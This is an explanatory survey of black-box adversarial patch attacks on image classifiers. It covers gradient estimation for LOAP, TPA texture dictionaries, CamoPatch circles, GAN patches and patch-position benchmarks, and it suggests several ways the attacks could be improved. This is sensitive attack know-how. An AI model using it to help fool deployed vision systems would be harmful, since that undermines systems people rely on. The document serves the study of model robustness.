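Another experiment by Roith and colleagues is closer to a movable patch and less favourable to greedy search. The attacker changes one pixel, choosing both its position and its colour, with 10,000 queries per picture. Consensus-based optimisation succeeded on 7.5% of pictures for Inception and 11.0% for VGG. A greedy search that kept one candidate and occasionally made very large jumps succeeded on only 4.3% and 4.8%. Its successes took about 30 queries on average. On the other pictures it failed with thousands of queries left, which suggests that it often got stuck early.

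That search didn't use the shrinking schedules of Patch-RS, and a single pixel allows far fewer partial improvements than a 20 by 20 square. Still, getting stuck is a plausible reason for some of the failures of Patch-RS. An attacker could test this by restarting from a new mosaic at a new position halfway through the query budget, though each attempt would then have only half the queries.

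## How is projected gradient descent adapted when gradients cannot be read?

Random search uses each score only to accept or reject a proposal. A white-box attacker can instead follow the gradient, the slope of the loss for each colour value. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to do this, and Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) describe it in *Prior Convictions* as the basis of some of the most powerful white-box attacks. A black-box attacker can also run PGD by estimating the gradient from queries. Croce and colleagues built one of the main attacks they compared with Patch-RS this way.

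### One step with the gradient in hand

For a patch in a fixed position, PGD repeats two operations. The attacker moves every colour value inside the square by the same small amount, up or down, whichever raises the loss. Then the attacker clips any value that has left the range from 0 to 1. With step size γ, the rule in the attack by Rao and colleagues is

δ_next = clip(δ + γ · M ⊙ sign(∇L), 0, 1)

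where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the colours, and "sign" turns each of its entries into +1 or −1. The mask M restricts the step to the square. The loss here is the cross-entropy of the true class, so the attack climbs despite the word "descent".

Suppose three colour values are 0.50, 0.98 and 0.30, their slopes are 0.004, 0.2 and −0.03, and the step size is 0.05. The first value becomes 0.55 and the third 0.25. The second would become 1.03, so the attacker clips it to 1. The first value moves by the full 0.05 even though its slope is fifty times smaller than the second's. If no value may change by more than 0.05 in one step, moving all of them by that amount raises the loss the most, at least while the loss is close to linear.

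The "projected" in projected gradient descent means returning to the nearest allowed point. This can be awkward for complicated constraints, but when the square's position is fixed, the allowed colours form a box, and clipping each value separately performs the projection.

Rao and colleagues start from random colours and keep the patch that reached the highest loss during the run, because the last patch isn't always the best. They also restart the attack from new random colours and positions, since a different start can lead to a better patch.

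### How white-box LOAP moves the square

Rao and colleagues' attack, which Croce and colleagues call LOAP (Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches), tries moving the square after each colour step. The full version tests all four directions and chooses the shift that most improves the loss. If no shift improves it, the patch stays where it is.

With four trial shifts, each step takes five forward passes instead of one. A version that tries one random direction takes two, 60% fewer. Rao and colleagues tested both versions on six models and two datasets of small images. With the same number of steps, the models' error rates differed by at most 2.2 percentage points between the two versions.

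The pseudocode accepts a shifted patch if it improves on the loss from before the latest colour step. It can therefore accept a move because the new colours are better, even if the recoloured patch would have done better in its old position. One more forward pass, on the recoloured patch in its old position, would fix this.

### Finding a slope with two queries

A black-box attacker can't run a backward pass. The simplest substitute is to raise one colour value slightly, query the model, and see how much the loss changed. Doing this for every value takes one query per value plus one for the unchanged picture. That comes to 1,201 queries for a 20 by 20 patch and 4,801 for a 40 by 40 patch, so an attacker with 10,000 queries could estimate eight gradients for the smaller patch. Attacks that make small changes to a whole picture need far more queries. *Prior Convictions* gives 268,204 for a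 single gradient on Inception v3.

The alternative is to change all the values at once in a random direction. Let v be a list of random numbers, one for each colour value in the patch, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The attacker queries two pictures, one with ηv added to the patch and one with ηv subtracted, where η sets the size of the change. Write g for the true gradient, ⟨g, v⟩ for the sum of the entry-by-entry products of g and v, and H for the curvature of the loss. Then

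L₁ = L(x + ηv) ≈ L(x) + η⟨g, v⟩ + (η²/2) vᵀHv

L₂ = L(x − ηv) ≈ L(x) − η⟨g, v⟩ + (η²/2) vᵀHv

Subtracting the second from the first cancels both L(x) and the curvature term, leaving

(L₁ − L₂)/(2η) ≈ ⟨g, v⟩

This single number is the slope of the loss along v. The attacker multiplies it by v to get a direction for changing the patch. Entry j of the result is the sum over i of gᵢvᵢvⱼ. On average, vᵢvⱼ is 0 when i differs from j and vⱼ² is 1, so the entry averages to gⱼ. Each random direction therefore gives a very noisy estimate of the gradient, but the noise averages to zero, so adding up several estimates reduces it relative to the gradient.

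For example, suppose a patch has two colour values, the true gradient is (0.8, −0.6), and η is 0.1. The losses below are invented to fit these values.

| Direction v | L₁ | L₂ | Slope along v | Added to the estimate | Running estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1.0) | 1.48 | 1.52 | −0.2 | (−0.10, −0.20) | (−0.10, −0.20) |
| (1.2, −0.4) | 1.62 | 1.38 | 1.2 | (1.44, −0.48) | (1.34, −0.68) |

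After the first direction, the estimate has the wrong sign for the first value. The second direction happens to lie close to the gradient, so its slope is large and it dominates the sum. The estimate is now too large, but PGD uses only the signs, and both signs are now correct.

A one-sided version would compare each noisy picture with the unchanged picture. For five directions, it would need six queries instead of ten, but the curvature term would no longer cancel.

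### Where the estimate comes from

Finite differences had already powered black-box attacks by 2017, mostly one coordinate at a time. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, replaced the coordinates with random directions and fed the result to PGD. They reached the formula from natural evolution strategies (NES), a family of methods for optimising without gradients. NES asks for the slope of the average loss over a cloud of noisy copies of the picture, instead of the slope at the picture itself. With normally distributed noise of size σ, that slope is

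∇E[L(x + σv)] = (1/σ) · E[L(x + σv) · v]

and the attacker can estimate the right-hand side by querying some of the copies. Pairing each v with −v reduces the noise and gives the two-sided formula above. The two derivations agree when σ is small. When it is large, the attacker gets the slope of a smoothed loss, which may differ a good deal from the slope at the current patch.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the targeted attack on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, changing each colour value by at most 0.05. It succeeded on 99.2% of them, with a median of 11,550 queries and a limit of one million. So PGD can work with rough gradients, at least for small changes to a whole picture.

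### The black-box version of LOAP

To attack patches with this estimator, Croce and colleagues kept the structure of LOAP and changed most of the numbers.

| Setting | White-box LOAP | Black-box LOAP |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | exact, from a backward pass | estimated from 5 random directions |
| Colour step | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Shifts tried per step | 4 | 1, in a random direction |
| Length of a shift | 5 pixels | 5 pixels |
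| Number of steps | 1,000 | about 909 with 10,000 queries |

The attack adds the noise only inside the square. Each step uses 11 queries, two for each of the five directions and one for the trial shift. A budget of 10,000 queries allows about 909 steps, and the 50,000 queries of a targeted attack allow about 4,545. The black-box attacker takes almost as many steps as the white-box one, so having fewer steps is unlikely to be its main handicap.

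The noise size is η = 10/(s√c), where s is the side length of the patch and c = 3 is the number of colour channels. Since s√c is the square root of the number of colour values in the patch, the whole noise pattern has a typical length of 10 whatever the patch size. For a 20 by 20 patch, η is 0.29, so a query typically moves each colour value by more than a quarter of its full range, while the step that follows moves it by only 0.02.

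This noise is far larger than the tiny change the derivation assumes, but Croce and colleagues tuned the settings for the highest final success rate, so wide noise presumably worked better than narrow noise. One possible reason is that the slope of the loss at a single patch is too erratic to follow for long, and the smoothed loss gives more useful directions. For scattered pixels, they chose a noise pattern of length 0.01, a thousand times shorter.

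Wide noise pushes a colour value out of range in one of the two queries if the value is already at 0 or 1, as many will be after a few hundred steps. The pseudocode doesn't clip the noisy pictures, but an attacker who can only upload ordinary image files would have to. Clipping would roughly halve the measured effect of every value at 0 or 1.

The attack adopts the new colours whatever they do to the loss, whereas Patch-RS checks whether a colour step helped. The one remaining query tests a shift. The square moves only five pixels at a time, so it can reach just one in 25 positions from a given start, unless an edge cuts a move short.

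### How far off the estimated direction is

The usual measure of how well an estimate matches the true gradient is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. A 20 by 20 patch has 1,200 colour values, so its gradient lies in a space with 1,200 dimensions, and five random directions cover very little of that space.

Scale the gradient to length 1 and pick 1,200 perpendicular directions at random. The squares of the gradient's components along them add up to 1, by Pythagoras's theorem. No direction is special, so each one accounts for 1/1,200 of the total on average. An attacker who measures the slope along k of these directions learns k/1,200 of the squared length, and the cosine is the square root of that share:

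cosine ≈ √(k/d)

with d the number of colour values. For five directions and a 20 by 20 patch, it is √(5/1,200) ≈ 0.065. For a 40 by 40 patch, which has 4,800 values, it is about 0.032. If the attacker had to spread the noise over a whole 224 by 224 picture, it would be about 0.006, so keeping the noise inside the patch helps a lot.

The argument makes four assumptions.

- The random directions are perpendicular. In practice they aren't quite, but in 1,200 dimensions two random directions have a typical cosine of only 0.03.
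- The loss is close to linear over the distance that the noise covers. With η at 0.29 it probably isn't, so the cosine with the exact gradient may be lower.
- The attacker starts each estimate from zero. Black-box LOAP doesn't.
- The figure is a typical value. Some estimates are better and some worse, and the plain average for five directions is slightly lower, about 0.061.

This analysis holds for any gradient, because the noise favours no direction. Without further information, no method could achieve a higher cosine on average, because an attacker who knows five slopes knows nothing about the gradient in the other 1,195 dimensions. *Prior Convictions* makes a similar point, proving that the NES estimate is close to the least-squares estimate, which is optimal in a certain sense. However, the proof's bound is loose. For 100 queries on an ImageNet picture, it allows a gap of 5/4 of the gradient's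 squared length, which is more than the largest value the least-squares term can take.

PGD uses only the signs of the estimate. If the gradient's entries roughly follow a bell curve, the share of correct signs is 1/2 + arcsin(0.065)/π, or about 52%. Of the 1,200 colour values, about 625 move the right way and 575 the wrong way. Under the same assumption, a step with the estimated signs raises the loss by about 6.5% as much as an equal-sized step with the true signs. For a 40 by 40 patch, about 51% of the signs are correct.

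Getting slightly more than half of the gradient's signs right can be enough if there are many values. In an experiment in *Prior Convictions* on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the attacker took one step of 0.05 over the whole picture. The attacker set a random 20% of the signs correctly and guessed the rest, so about 60% were right. The classifier misclassified more than 60% of the pictures. A patch attacker who wanted 60% of the signs right would need well over 100 directions per step, which takes more than 200 queries.

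### Better estimates or more steps

Ilyas and colleagues note that an attacker with a budget of L queries who uses N queries per gradient estimate gets L/N steps. Doubling the number of random directions halves the number of steps but raises the cosine between the estimated and true gradients by a factor of only √2.

The next table shows this calculation for a 20 by 20 patch with 10,000 queries and one trial shift per step. The last column is the number of steps times the cosine, which is how many true-gradient steps of the same size would make the same progress on a linear loss.

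| Random directions | Queries per step | Steps | Cosine | Equivalent true-gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3,333 | 0.03 | 96 |
| 5 | 11 | 909 | 0.065 | 59 |
| 25 | 51 | 196 | 0.14 | 28 |
| 50 | 101 | 99 | 0.20 | 20 |
| Every value separately | 1,202 | 8 | 1.00 | 8 |

By this count, many rough steps make more progress than a few good ones. The 909 steps of black-box LOAP amount to 59 good steps, which at 0.02 each are just enough to move a colour value from one end of its range to the other. The attack should therefore be slow but still able to work, which is consistent with its succeeding on a fair share of pictures while doing worse than Patch-RS.

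But the table holds the step size fixed, which understates the benefit of accurate estimates, because an attacker with a reliable direction can take longer steps. If the loss has the same curvature in every direction and the attacker always picks the best step length, that length is proportional to the cosine, and the gain per step is proportional to the cosine squared, which is k/d. Since a step takes about 2k queries, k cancels out and the gain per query hardly depends on the number of directions. The one extra query for the trial shift then makes larger k slightly more efficient.

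Rao and colleagues used exact gradients to attack 32 by 32 pictures with an 8 by 8 patch in a random place. With 10 steps from each of three starts, an undefended network was wrong on 96.9% of pictures, including those it got wrong without the patch. For a network they had trained on such patches, the figure rose from 18.1% with 100 steps to 57.2% with 1,000, so the value of extra steps depends heavily on the model. The patch is also large for those pictures, at 6.25% of the area, so a small patch on ImageNet may need more steps.

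Croce and colleagues provide some direct evidence on how many random directions to use per step, though it comes from attacks that change scattered pixels. Their untargeted version of PGD used one direction, and they found that more gave a similar success rate but used more queries. Their targeted version used 50. For patches, they tuned the settings and chose five, but they don't report how the alternatives did.

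### Carrying over the last estimate

Black-box LOAP gets more out of its five directions by reusing old ones. Instead of starting from zero, the estimate at each step starts from the estimate at the previous step, and the attacker adds the new measurements to it:

ĝ_t = ĝ_(t−1) + Σ (L₁ − L₂)/(2η) · v

where the sum runs over the five new directions. This makes sense if the gradient changes slowly. *Prior Convictions* shows that it does for whole pictures. Along the path of an NES attack, the true gradients at successive steps had a cosine of about 0.9, and they stayed clearly correlated even when the steps were as long as 4.0. A colour step in a 20 by 20 patch has a length of at most 0.7, so the same may hold there, though nobody in these experiments measured it for patches.

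The published rule adds new measurements without ever reducing the weight of old ones. If the gradient never changed, the attacker would in effect collect five more directions at every step, and after 50 steps the estimate's cosine with the true gradient would be about 0.4 instead of 0.065. But the gradient does change. Suppose it keeps a cosine of 0.9 from one step to the next and the changes compound, so that its cosine with the gradient ten steps earlier is 0.35. The estimate's cosine with the current gradient then peaks at about 0.13 after a dozen steps. By around step 95 it is back to 0.065, no better than a fresh estimate, and by step 909 it has fallen to about 0.02 because hundreds of outdated measurements outweigh the new ones.

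That calculation is probably too pessimistic. The gradient of the cross-entropy grows as the model becomes less sure of the true class, which gives recent measurements more weight. Some part of the gradient may also persist for much longer than ten steps. Still, multiplying the old estimate by a number such as 0.9 before adding to it would be an easy improvement, since it would keep the benefit and let old measurements fade.

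*Prior Convictions* gives a rough measure of how much it helps to carry the gradient estimate over from one step to the next. Its attack updates a running estimate with two queries at a time, a method borrowed from bandit optimisation, where a player learns only the loss from the move just made. On Inception v3, with small changes to whole pictures and at most 10,000 queries, plain NES failed on 22.2% of pictures and the attack with carry-over failed on 11.6%. On the pictures where NES succeeded, the average number of queries fell from 1,735 to 1,214. The two attacks also update the estimate differently, so carry-over may not explain the whole improvement.

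*Prior Convictions* got a larger improvement from a second idea, which was to divide the picture into tiles and estimate one gradient value per tile and colour channel. This works because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients. When tiles of 6 by 6 pixels were added to carry-over, failures fell to 4.6%. Croce and colleagues' patch attack uses carry-over but not tiles, and draws separate noise for every colour value.

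Tiles look promising for patches. Dividing a 20 by 20 patch into tiles of 5 by 5 pixels leaves 48 values to estimate instead of 1,200, and five random directions would give a cosine of √(5/48) ≈ 0.32 with the tile-averaged gradient. The cosine with the full gradient would be lower because averaging loses detail. If the gradient values at neighbouring pixels were unrelated, it would be 0.065, the same as without tiles, but any similarity between them would raise it. The early proposals of Patch-RS exploit the same similarity by painting whole squares in one colour. As with Patch-RS, the attacker would need to move to smaller pieces later, because tiles can't adjust single pixels.

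### CamoPatch's version and ZO-AdaMM

In *CamoPatch*, Williams and Li compare their own patch attack with a different black-box version of LOAP, which uses the gradient estimator from Ilyas and colleagues with n = 50 and η = 0.001. The patches are 40 by 40, and the number of steps that 10,000 queries allow depends on what n counts. Ilyas and colleagues describe n in their text as the number of noisy images, including mirrored ones, so each gradient takes 50 queries. Their pseudocode instead loops through n directions and queries the model twice for each, so each gradient takes 100.

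Their results favour the lower number, though not conclusively. The median of 11,550 queries for their own attack is a multiple of 50 but not of 100, but a median can fall halfway between the values for two pictures. Williams and Li call n the number of iterations, which fits the pseudocode better. Counting one trial shift per step, their attack takes about 196 steps with a cosine of 0.07 if n counts pictures, or 99 steps with a cosine of 0.10 if it counts directions. Croce and colleagues' settings would give 909 steps with a cosine of 0.03 on the same patch and budget. With equal step sizes and a linear loss, these amount to roughly 14, 10 and 29 true-gradient steps, so the version in *CamoPatch* may be the weaker one even before counting the carry-over.

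Its noise is also 144 times narrower than Croce and colleagues' for a patch of this size. This keeps the estimate close to the true local slope, but it works only if the attacker can submit unrounded numbers. The colour levels in an ordinary image file are 0.0039 apart, so rounding would erase noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 from all but about 5% of the values. *Prior Convictions* gives the general rule that a smaller η makes the estimate more accurate but also more sensitive to limited precision and noise.

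ZO-AdaMM (zeroth-order adaptive momentum method) is another way to handle noisy gradient estimates. "Zeroth-order" means that it uses only values of the loss. It moves along a running average of past gradient estimates in which old ones gradually fade, so earlier measurements still contribute but outdated ones don't accumulate. It also adapts the step size for each colour value, taking smaller steps where recent estimates have been large.

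The method was first used to find the smallest change that fools a whole batch of images. Croce and colleagues adapted it to universal patches and dropped the penalty on the size of the change, because patches don't need it. Their version draws ten random perturbations per step, using one query for each, with a learning rate of 0.1. For a 50 by 50 patch, ten directions give an estimated gradient whose cosine similarity with the true gradient is about 0.037 before averaging over steps.

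## What other ways of building a black-box patch have been tried?

Some attackers restrict what the patch can look like so that fewer numbers describe it. An attacker who tries five random directions learns little about a patch with 1,200 colour values, but would learn a lot if 12 numbers described the patch. The restriction makes the search smaller, but it also excludes some patches that might have worked.

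| What the attacker puts in the picture | Numbers to choose |
|---|---|
| One square cut from a ready-made texture | 5 |
| Three grey rectangles of any size | 12 |
| Three rectangles, each with its own colour | 21 |
| One square painted with 100 circles | 702 |
| One 40 by 40 square with free colours | 4,802 |

### Single-colour rectangles

The three black rectangles of Fawzi and Frossard need four numbers each, the coordinates of two opposite corners. Each step of their random walk adds normally distributed noise to the coordinates, then accepts the new rectangles with probability

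min(1, [(1 − P′) · exp(−A′/σ²)] / [(1 − P) · exp(−A/σ²)])

where P is the model's probability for the true class, A is the number of covered pixels, and the dashes mark the candidate. If the area stays the same and the chance of a wrong answer would fall from 20% to 10%, the walk accepts the step half the time.

The area penalty is much weaker than it looks. Fawzi and Frossard set σ to 2,000, so σ² is 4 million, and blacking out an entire 224 by 224 picture would reduce the exponential factor by only about 1%. Since they describe their boxes as relatively small, the printed formula or the value of σ may be wrong.

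Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020), in *PatchAttack*, used reinforcement learning to place the rectangles. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries out choices and makes those that earn high rewards more likely. For an untargeted attack, the reward is

r = ln(1 − P) − A/σ²

This is the logarithm of the quantity that Fawzi and Frossard's rule compares, so the two searches have the same kind of goal.

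The agent is a small recurrent network that picks the 12 coordinates one after another, sampling each from a probability distribution that depends on the earlier picks. The attacker draws the rectangles and uses one query to calculate the reward r. To train the agent, the attacker lowers the loss −(r − b) · ln Q, where Q is the probability of the agent's picks and b is a baseline, usually an average of recent rewards. Picks with a reward above the baseline become more likely. Without the baseline, every pick would become less likely, because r is never positive.

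Unlike random search, the agent also learns from bad proposals. The next table shows how much this helped in untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 with 10,000 queries per picture. All four versions cut the network's accuracy from 72.8% to 0.4% or less.

| Search | Colour | Area covered | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | grey | 18.05% | 10,000 |
| Random walk | free | 16.88% | 10,000 |
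| Reinforcement learning | grey | 6.57% | 9,659 |
| Reinforcement learning | free | 5.41% | 9,681 |

Changing the search reduced the area covered by about 11 percentage points, while letting the colour vary reduced it by only about one. But if the random walk kept Fawzi and Frossard's σ of 2,000, the penalty barely favoured smaller areas, and part of the 11-point reduction would come from the penalty rather than the search.

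The best version covers about 2,700 pixels, nearly seven times as many as a 20 by 20 square. In targeted attacks on ResNet-50, it produced the target class on 25.9% of pictures while covering 18.45% of the area. The random walk with grey rectangles succeeded on 23.2% while covering 71.54%. Yang and colleagues explain that a plain rectangle can hide part of the object but can't add anything that looks like the target class. Using a single colour leaves the attacker very few numbers to search, but the patches have to be large and most targeted attacks fail.

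### Textures from a dictionary

Yang and colleagues' Texture-based Patch Attack (TPA) adds evidence for the target class by pasting in textures typical of it. The textures come from a dictionary that the attacker builds before sending any queries.

1. Collect training pictures of each ImageNet class and run them through VGG19, a public network trained on the same classes.
2. Use Grad-CAM, a method that maps which parts of a picture most affected the network's decision, to mask out everything except the most relevant regions.
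3. Record the texture of what remains. VGG19 has many filters, each of which responds to some local pattern. For every pair of filters in a layer, the attacker multiplies their responses at each position and adds up the products. The result, called a Gram matrix, records which patterns occur together but not where they are.
4. Join the Gram matrices from four layers into one long list per picture, and sort each class's lists into 30 groups of similar textures.
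5. For each group's average, start from random noise and adjust an image for 10,000 steps until its Gram matrices match.

For the 1,000 ImageNet classes, this produces 30,000 texture images. Generating them takes a lot of computing, but the attacker does it only once and can reuse the dictionary on other networks.

For each patch, the agent then picks five numbers. Two give the patch's position in the picture, one selects a texture from the chosen class, and two give the position of the square to cut from that texture. The square's size is fixed, so the reward no longer needs an area penalty. In a targeted attack, the reward is ln P_t, where P_t is the model's probability for the target class. This is the cross-entropy loss from the cat and fox example with its sign reversed, so the reward would be −2.63 for patch A and −0.46 for patch C.

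If the textures are as large as the picture, a 20 by 20 patch has about 53 billion possible combinations of position, texture and crop. This is far fewer than the 10^361 colourings available to Patch-RS, and most choices already contain material from the right class. However, the attacker can't repair a nearly successful patch by changing a few pixels.

TPA instead adds more patches. The attacker trains the first agent until it succeeds or its reward stops improving. If the image still doesn't fool the model, the attacker leaves the patch in place and trains a new agent to add another. The averages below are for ResNet-50. The last column is the total area divided by the area of one patch, which gives the minimum number of patches because they may overlap.

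| Goal | Size of each patch | Average queries | Total area | Patches used, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 2% | 983 | 3.10% | 1.6 |
| Untargeted | 4% | 1,137 | 5.06% | 1.3 |
| Targeted | 2% | 15,728 | 7.80% | 3.9 |
| Targeted | 4% | 8,643 | 9.97% | 2.5 |
| Targeted | 10% | 3,747 | 15.36% | 1.5 |

In targeted attacks, larger patches save queries because the attacker trains fewer agents, but they cover more of the picture. Most of these attacks also break the rule of one square per picture. When Croce and colleagues limited TPA to a single small square, it succeeded far less often than in its inventors' tests.

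The dictionary seems to matter more than the reinforcement learning. When Yang and colleagues ran the random walk with textured patches, it reached the target class about as often as TPA (99.8% against 99.7%), though it needed 14,345 queries to TPA's 8,643. With coloured rectangles, the same kind of walk had succeeded on only 24.8% of pictures, even though the rectangles covered 69.63% of the area, so a lack of space can't explain its failures.

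But the dictionary requires more than access to the scores. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021), a survey of black-box attacks, lists needing no knowledge of the dataset as an advantage of score-based attacks. A TPA attacker, however, needs pictures of the target class and a network that recognises it. Both are free to download for an ImageNet classifier, but the attacker might have neither for a company's private classifier, with classes such as defects in its own products. Patch-RS would work the same way on both classifiers.

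Yang and colleagues also tested whether ordinary white-box patches could replace the textures. They made one patch per class on VGG19, each covering 8.95% of the picture. The patches made VGG19 predict the target class on 98.2% of pictures, but succeeded on at most 1.7% on four other networks. The textures also come from VGG19 and work on those networks, so they appear to depend less on the peculiarities of one network. The comparison favours TPA, though, because TPA uses thousands of queries to fit its textures to each picture, while the white-box patches seem to have had no such search.

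### Circles that imitate the covered area

Patches made by TPA and Patch-RS usually stand out. In CamoPatch, Williams and Li try to make the patch resemble the part of the picture it covers. They paint 100 overlapping circles on a black square, an idea from computer art, where programs approximate pictures with simple shapes. Seven numbers describe each circle: two for its centre, one for its radius, three for its colour and one for its transparency. A half-transparent circle mixes its colour with what is beneath it, so a few circles can produce many shades.

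The patch starts with random circles. At each colour step, the attacker copies the patch, adds normally distributed noise (standard deviation 0.1) to the properties of the copy's circles, queries the model, and keeps only one of the two versions. This is a (1+1) evolution strategy, named for its one parent and one child, and it is close to the random search in Patch-RS. The main differences are that the noise doesn't shrink over time and that the attacker changes circles instead of pixels. A separate search moves the square.

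The larger change is in the goal. Patch-RS looks for any colours that fool the model, whereas CamoPatch solves

minimise ‖x_sq − δ‖₂ subject to L(x̃) < 0

Here x_sq is the part of the original picture under the square, and the l2 distance ‖·‖₂ is the square root of the summed squared differences between colour values. If only one of the two versions fools the model, the attacker keeps that one. If both do, the attacker keeps the one with the smaller distance. If neither does, the attacker chooses between them using only the loss.

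Suppose the current patch has a margin loss of −0.9 and a distance of 0.35 from the original, and its child has a loss of −0.02 and a distance of 0.30. The child replaces it because both fool the model and the child is closer to the original, even though the true class now scores almost as high as the wrong one. Finished patches may therefore barely fool the model, and a slight disturbance such as image compression could make them fail. The attack also can't save queries by stopping at the first success, since it uses the rest of its 10,000 queries to improve the camouflage.

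In targeted attacks, no patch can meet the printed rule's condition L < 0, because Williams and Li use cross-entropy loss, which is never negative, for these attacks. A working version would need a separate check of the predicted class, like the one in the Patch-RS code.

The table gives the average l2 distance of successful untargeted attacks for CamoPatch, Patch-RS, and a modified Patch-RS that also prefers smaller distances once the model misclassifies the image. All three use 40 by 40 patches.

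| Network | CamoPatch | Modified Patch-RS | Patch-RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.74 |

The CamoPatch distance is a seventh of the Patch-RS distance on VGG-16 and about an eighth on ResNet-50. The last network was trained on deliberately altered pictures, and fooling it took a more visible patch.

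Patch-RS can't blend in because each of its colour channels is either 0 or 1, which gives it only eight colours. All eight are 0.5 away from mid-grey in every channel. For a brown pixel (0.45, 0.30, 0.20), the closest is black, which is still an average of 0.32 away per channel. The modified version has the same eight colours, but preferring smaller distances removed about a third of the original distance on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Much of what remained probably comes from the extreme colours, although the two attacks differ in other ways, and a Patch-RS with intermediate shades would be a better test.

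The unit of these distances is unclear. A 40 by 40 patch has 4,800 colour values, so the plain l2 distance for a patch in extreme colours would usually be above 30. The figures would make more sense as root-mean-square differences per colour value. On that reading, 0.09 is about 23 of the 255 steps in an image file, and 0.63 is about 161. But Williams and Li also report an absolute difference of 0.11 for CamoPatch on VGG-16, and an average absolute difference can't be larger than a root-mean-square one. At least one of the measures must use another scale, so the ratios between attacks are safer to rely on than the values.

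A small distance also isn't quite the same as being hard to see. A fine pattern of black and white pixels looks grey from far enough away, yet its l2 distance from solid grey is large. A faint circle on a clear sky can catch the eye even though its l2 distance from the plain sky is small.

Using 100 circles reduces the patch from 4,800 colour values to 700 numbers and allows any shade, but the attacker can no longer control single pixels. More circles would allow finer detail, but when Williams and Li tried 300, none of those versions was among their four most successful. They suspect that the one-parent search works poorly with so many properties. Even with 100 circles, attacking one picture took over seven minutes on their graphics card.

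### Patches from a generator network

Another way to get natural-looking patches is to train a network, called a generator, to produce them. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a second network is trained to tell the generator's output from real images, and training against it makes the generator's output more realistic. Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, describe an earlier attack of this type, PS-GAN, which adds a term to the usual GAN training objective that rewards fooling the classifier.

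Their own attack is called a conditional GAN, but its training objective contains no second network. The generator receives a seed patch δ and returns an altered patch G(δ). Training reduces the sum of three losses:

- the cross-entropy loss for the target class,
- the pixel difference between G(δ) and the seed,
- the difference between their features in VGG16, which is meant to keep the patch looking natural.

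The last two restrict the patch to images similar to the seed. The attacker applies Grad-CAM to a surrogate ResNet-50 and puts the patch where the map peaks. Kazoom and colleagues count a patch as realistic if at least eight of ten people judge it to blend into the scene, which tests visibility more directly than the l2 distance does. A trained generator can produce a patch in a single pass, although a full run of the method takes up to 24 hours.

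The training procedure that Kazoom and colleagues describe doesn't support their claim that the attack is purely black-box. Each update follows the gradient of the summed losses, and the first loss contains the attacked model's probability for the target class. Computing the exact gradient of that loss requires white-box access, and the paper gives neither a method for estimating it from queries nor a query count. Kazoom and colleagues stress that the attacked models are "frozen", which means only that their weights don't change during training.

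The claim could instead rest on transfer, if the generator was trained against the surrogate and its patches then fooled other networks. The paper doesn't report such a test separately. It reports success rates above 99% on all six ImageNet networks with 64 by 64 patches, which cover 8.2% of the picture. Transfer that reliable would be surprising, because the VGG19 patches of Yang and colleagues covered slightly more and almost never reached the target class on other networks. The surrogate makes the choice of position black-box, but the colours appear to come from a white-box attack.

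An attacker could make the method truly score-based by training the generator on a surrogate and then using queries to search for a good seed. This would resemble TPA with an unlimited supply of textures and would need the same kind of training data.

Some of the reported numbers also conflict. For a centred 64 by 64 patch, the main results give a success rate of 79.89% on ViT-B/16. An appendix gives 99.89% for what seems to be the same test, with the same accuracy before the attack. In that appendix, training only to reach the target class succeeds on 73.84% of pictures with Grad-CAM placement, and adding both realism losses raises this to 99.99%. Those losses pull the patch back towards the seed, so one would expect them to make the attack harder. They might make training more stable, but the paper doesn't test this.

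## How much does the position of the square matter?

The generator attack of Kazoom and colleagues picks one position before it makes the patch, while Patch-RS and CamoPatch keep moving the square as they change its colours. Each move uses a query that the attacker could have used to change a colour. Whether moving the square is worthwhile depends on how much success varies between positions and how many queries it takes to find a good position while the colours are still changing.

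### One finished patch in thousands of places

Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, measured the variation by pasting patches at positions all over the picture. Their benchmark, PatchMap, uses the ten patches of *ImageNet-Patch* (2022), each optimised against several networks at once so that it would also work on others. Each patch was designed to make a network answer with one class, such as "plate" or "electric guitar", but Kimhi and colleagues count any wrong answer as a success.

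The benchmark tests patches against an ordinary ResNet-50 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The patches are 50 by 50 pixels, with versions shrunk to 25 by 25 and 10 by 10. The positions form a grid of 112 by 112 points, two pixels apart. The colours stay the same at every position, so the benchmark shows how much position matters for a finished patch. An attacker who could recolour the patch for each position would probably find more positions that work.

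The table gives success rates on pictures that ResNet-50 classifies correctly without a patch. In the last column, a picture counts as fooled if the patch works in at least one position.

| Patch | Side in pixels | Random position | Over the object | Best position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate | 50 | 39% | 46% | 84% |
| Plate | 25 | 19% | 21% | 79% |
| Guitar | 50 | 32% | 36% | 94% |
| Guitar | 25 | 19% | 22% | 82% |

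Choosing the best position more than doubles the success rate of the large patches and roughly quadruples that of the smaller ones. The Plate patch beats the Guitar patch at a random position but loses to it by ten points at the best one, so a ranking based on random positions may not hold for an attacker who can choose the position.

Good positions are fairly common. If the large Plate patch works at 39% of positions on average, and 84% of pictures have at least one position that works, then on the pictures it can fool, it works at about 46% of positions on average. For the 25 by 25 version, the figure is about 24%. A few random tries would therefore be enough on many pictures, but on difficult ones only a handful of positions may work.

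Even the 10 by 10 patches fooled the network in at least one position on 69% (Plate) and 71% (Guitar) of pictures, which is surprisingly high for 0.2% of the area. Patch-RS reached 79.5% on a ResNet, but it used patches with four times as many pixels and chose their colours separately for each picture. Kimhi and colleagues don't report how often a plain grey square would fool the network, so we can't tell from the benchmark how much of the effect comes from the patch's pattern and how much from covering something important.

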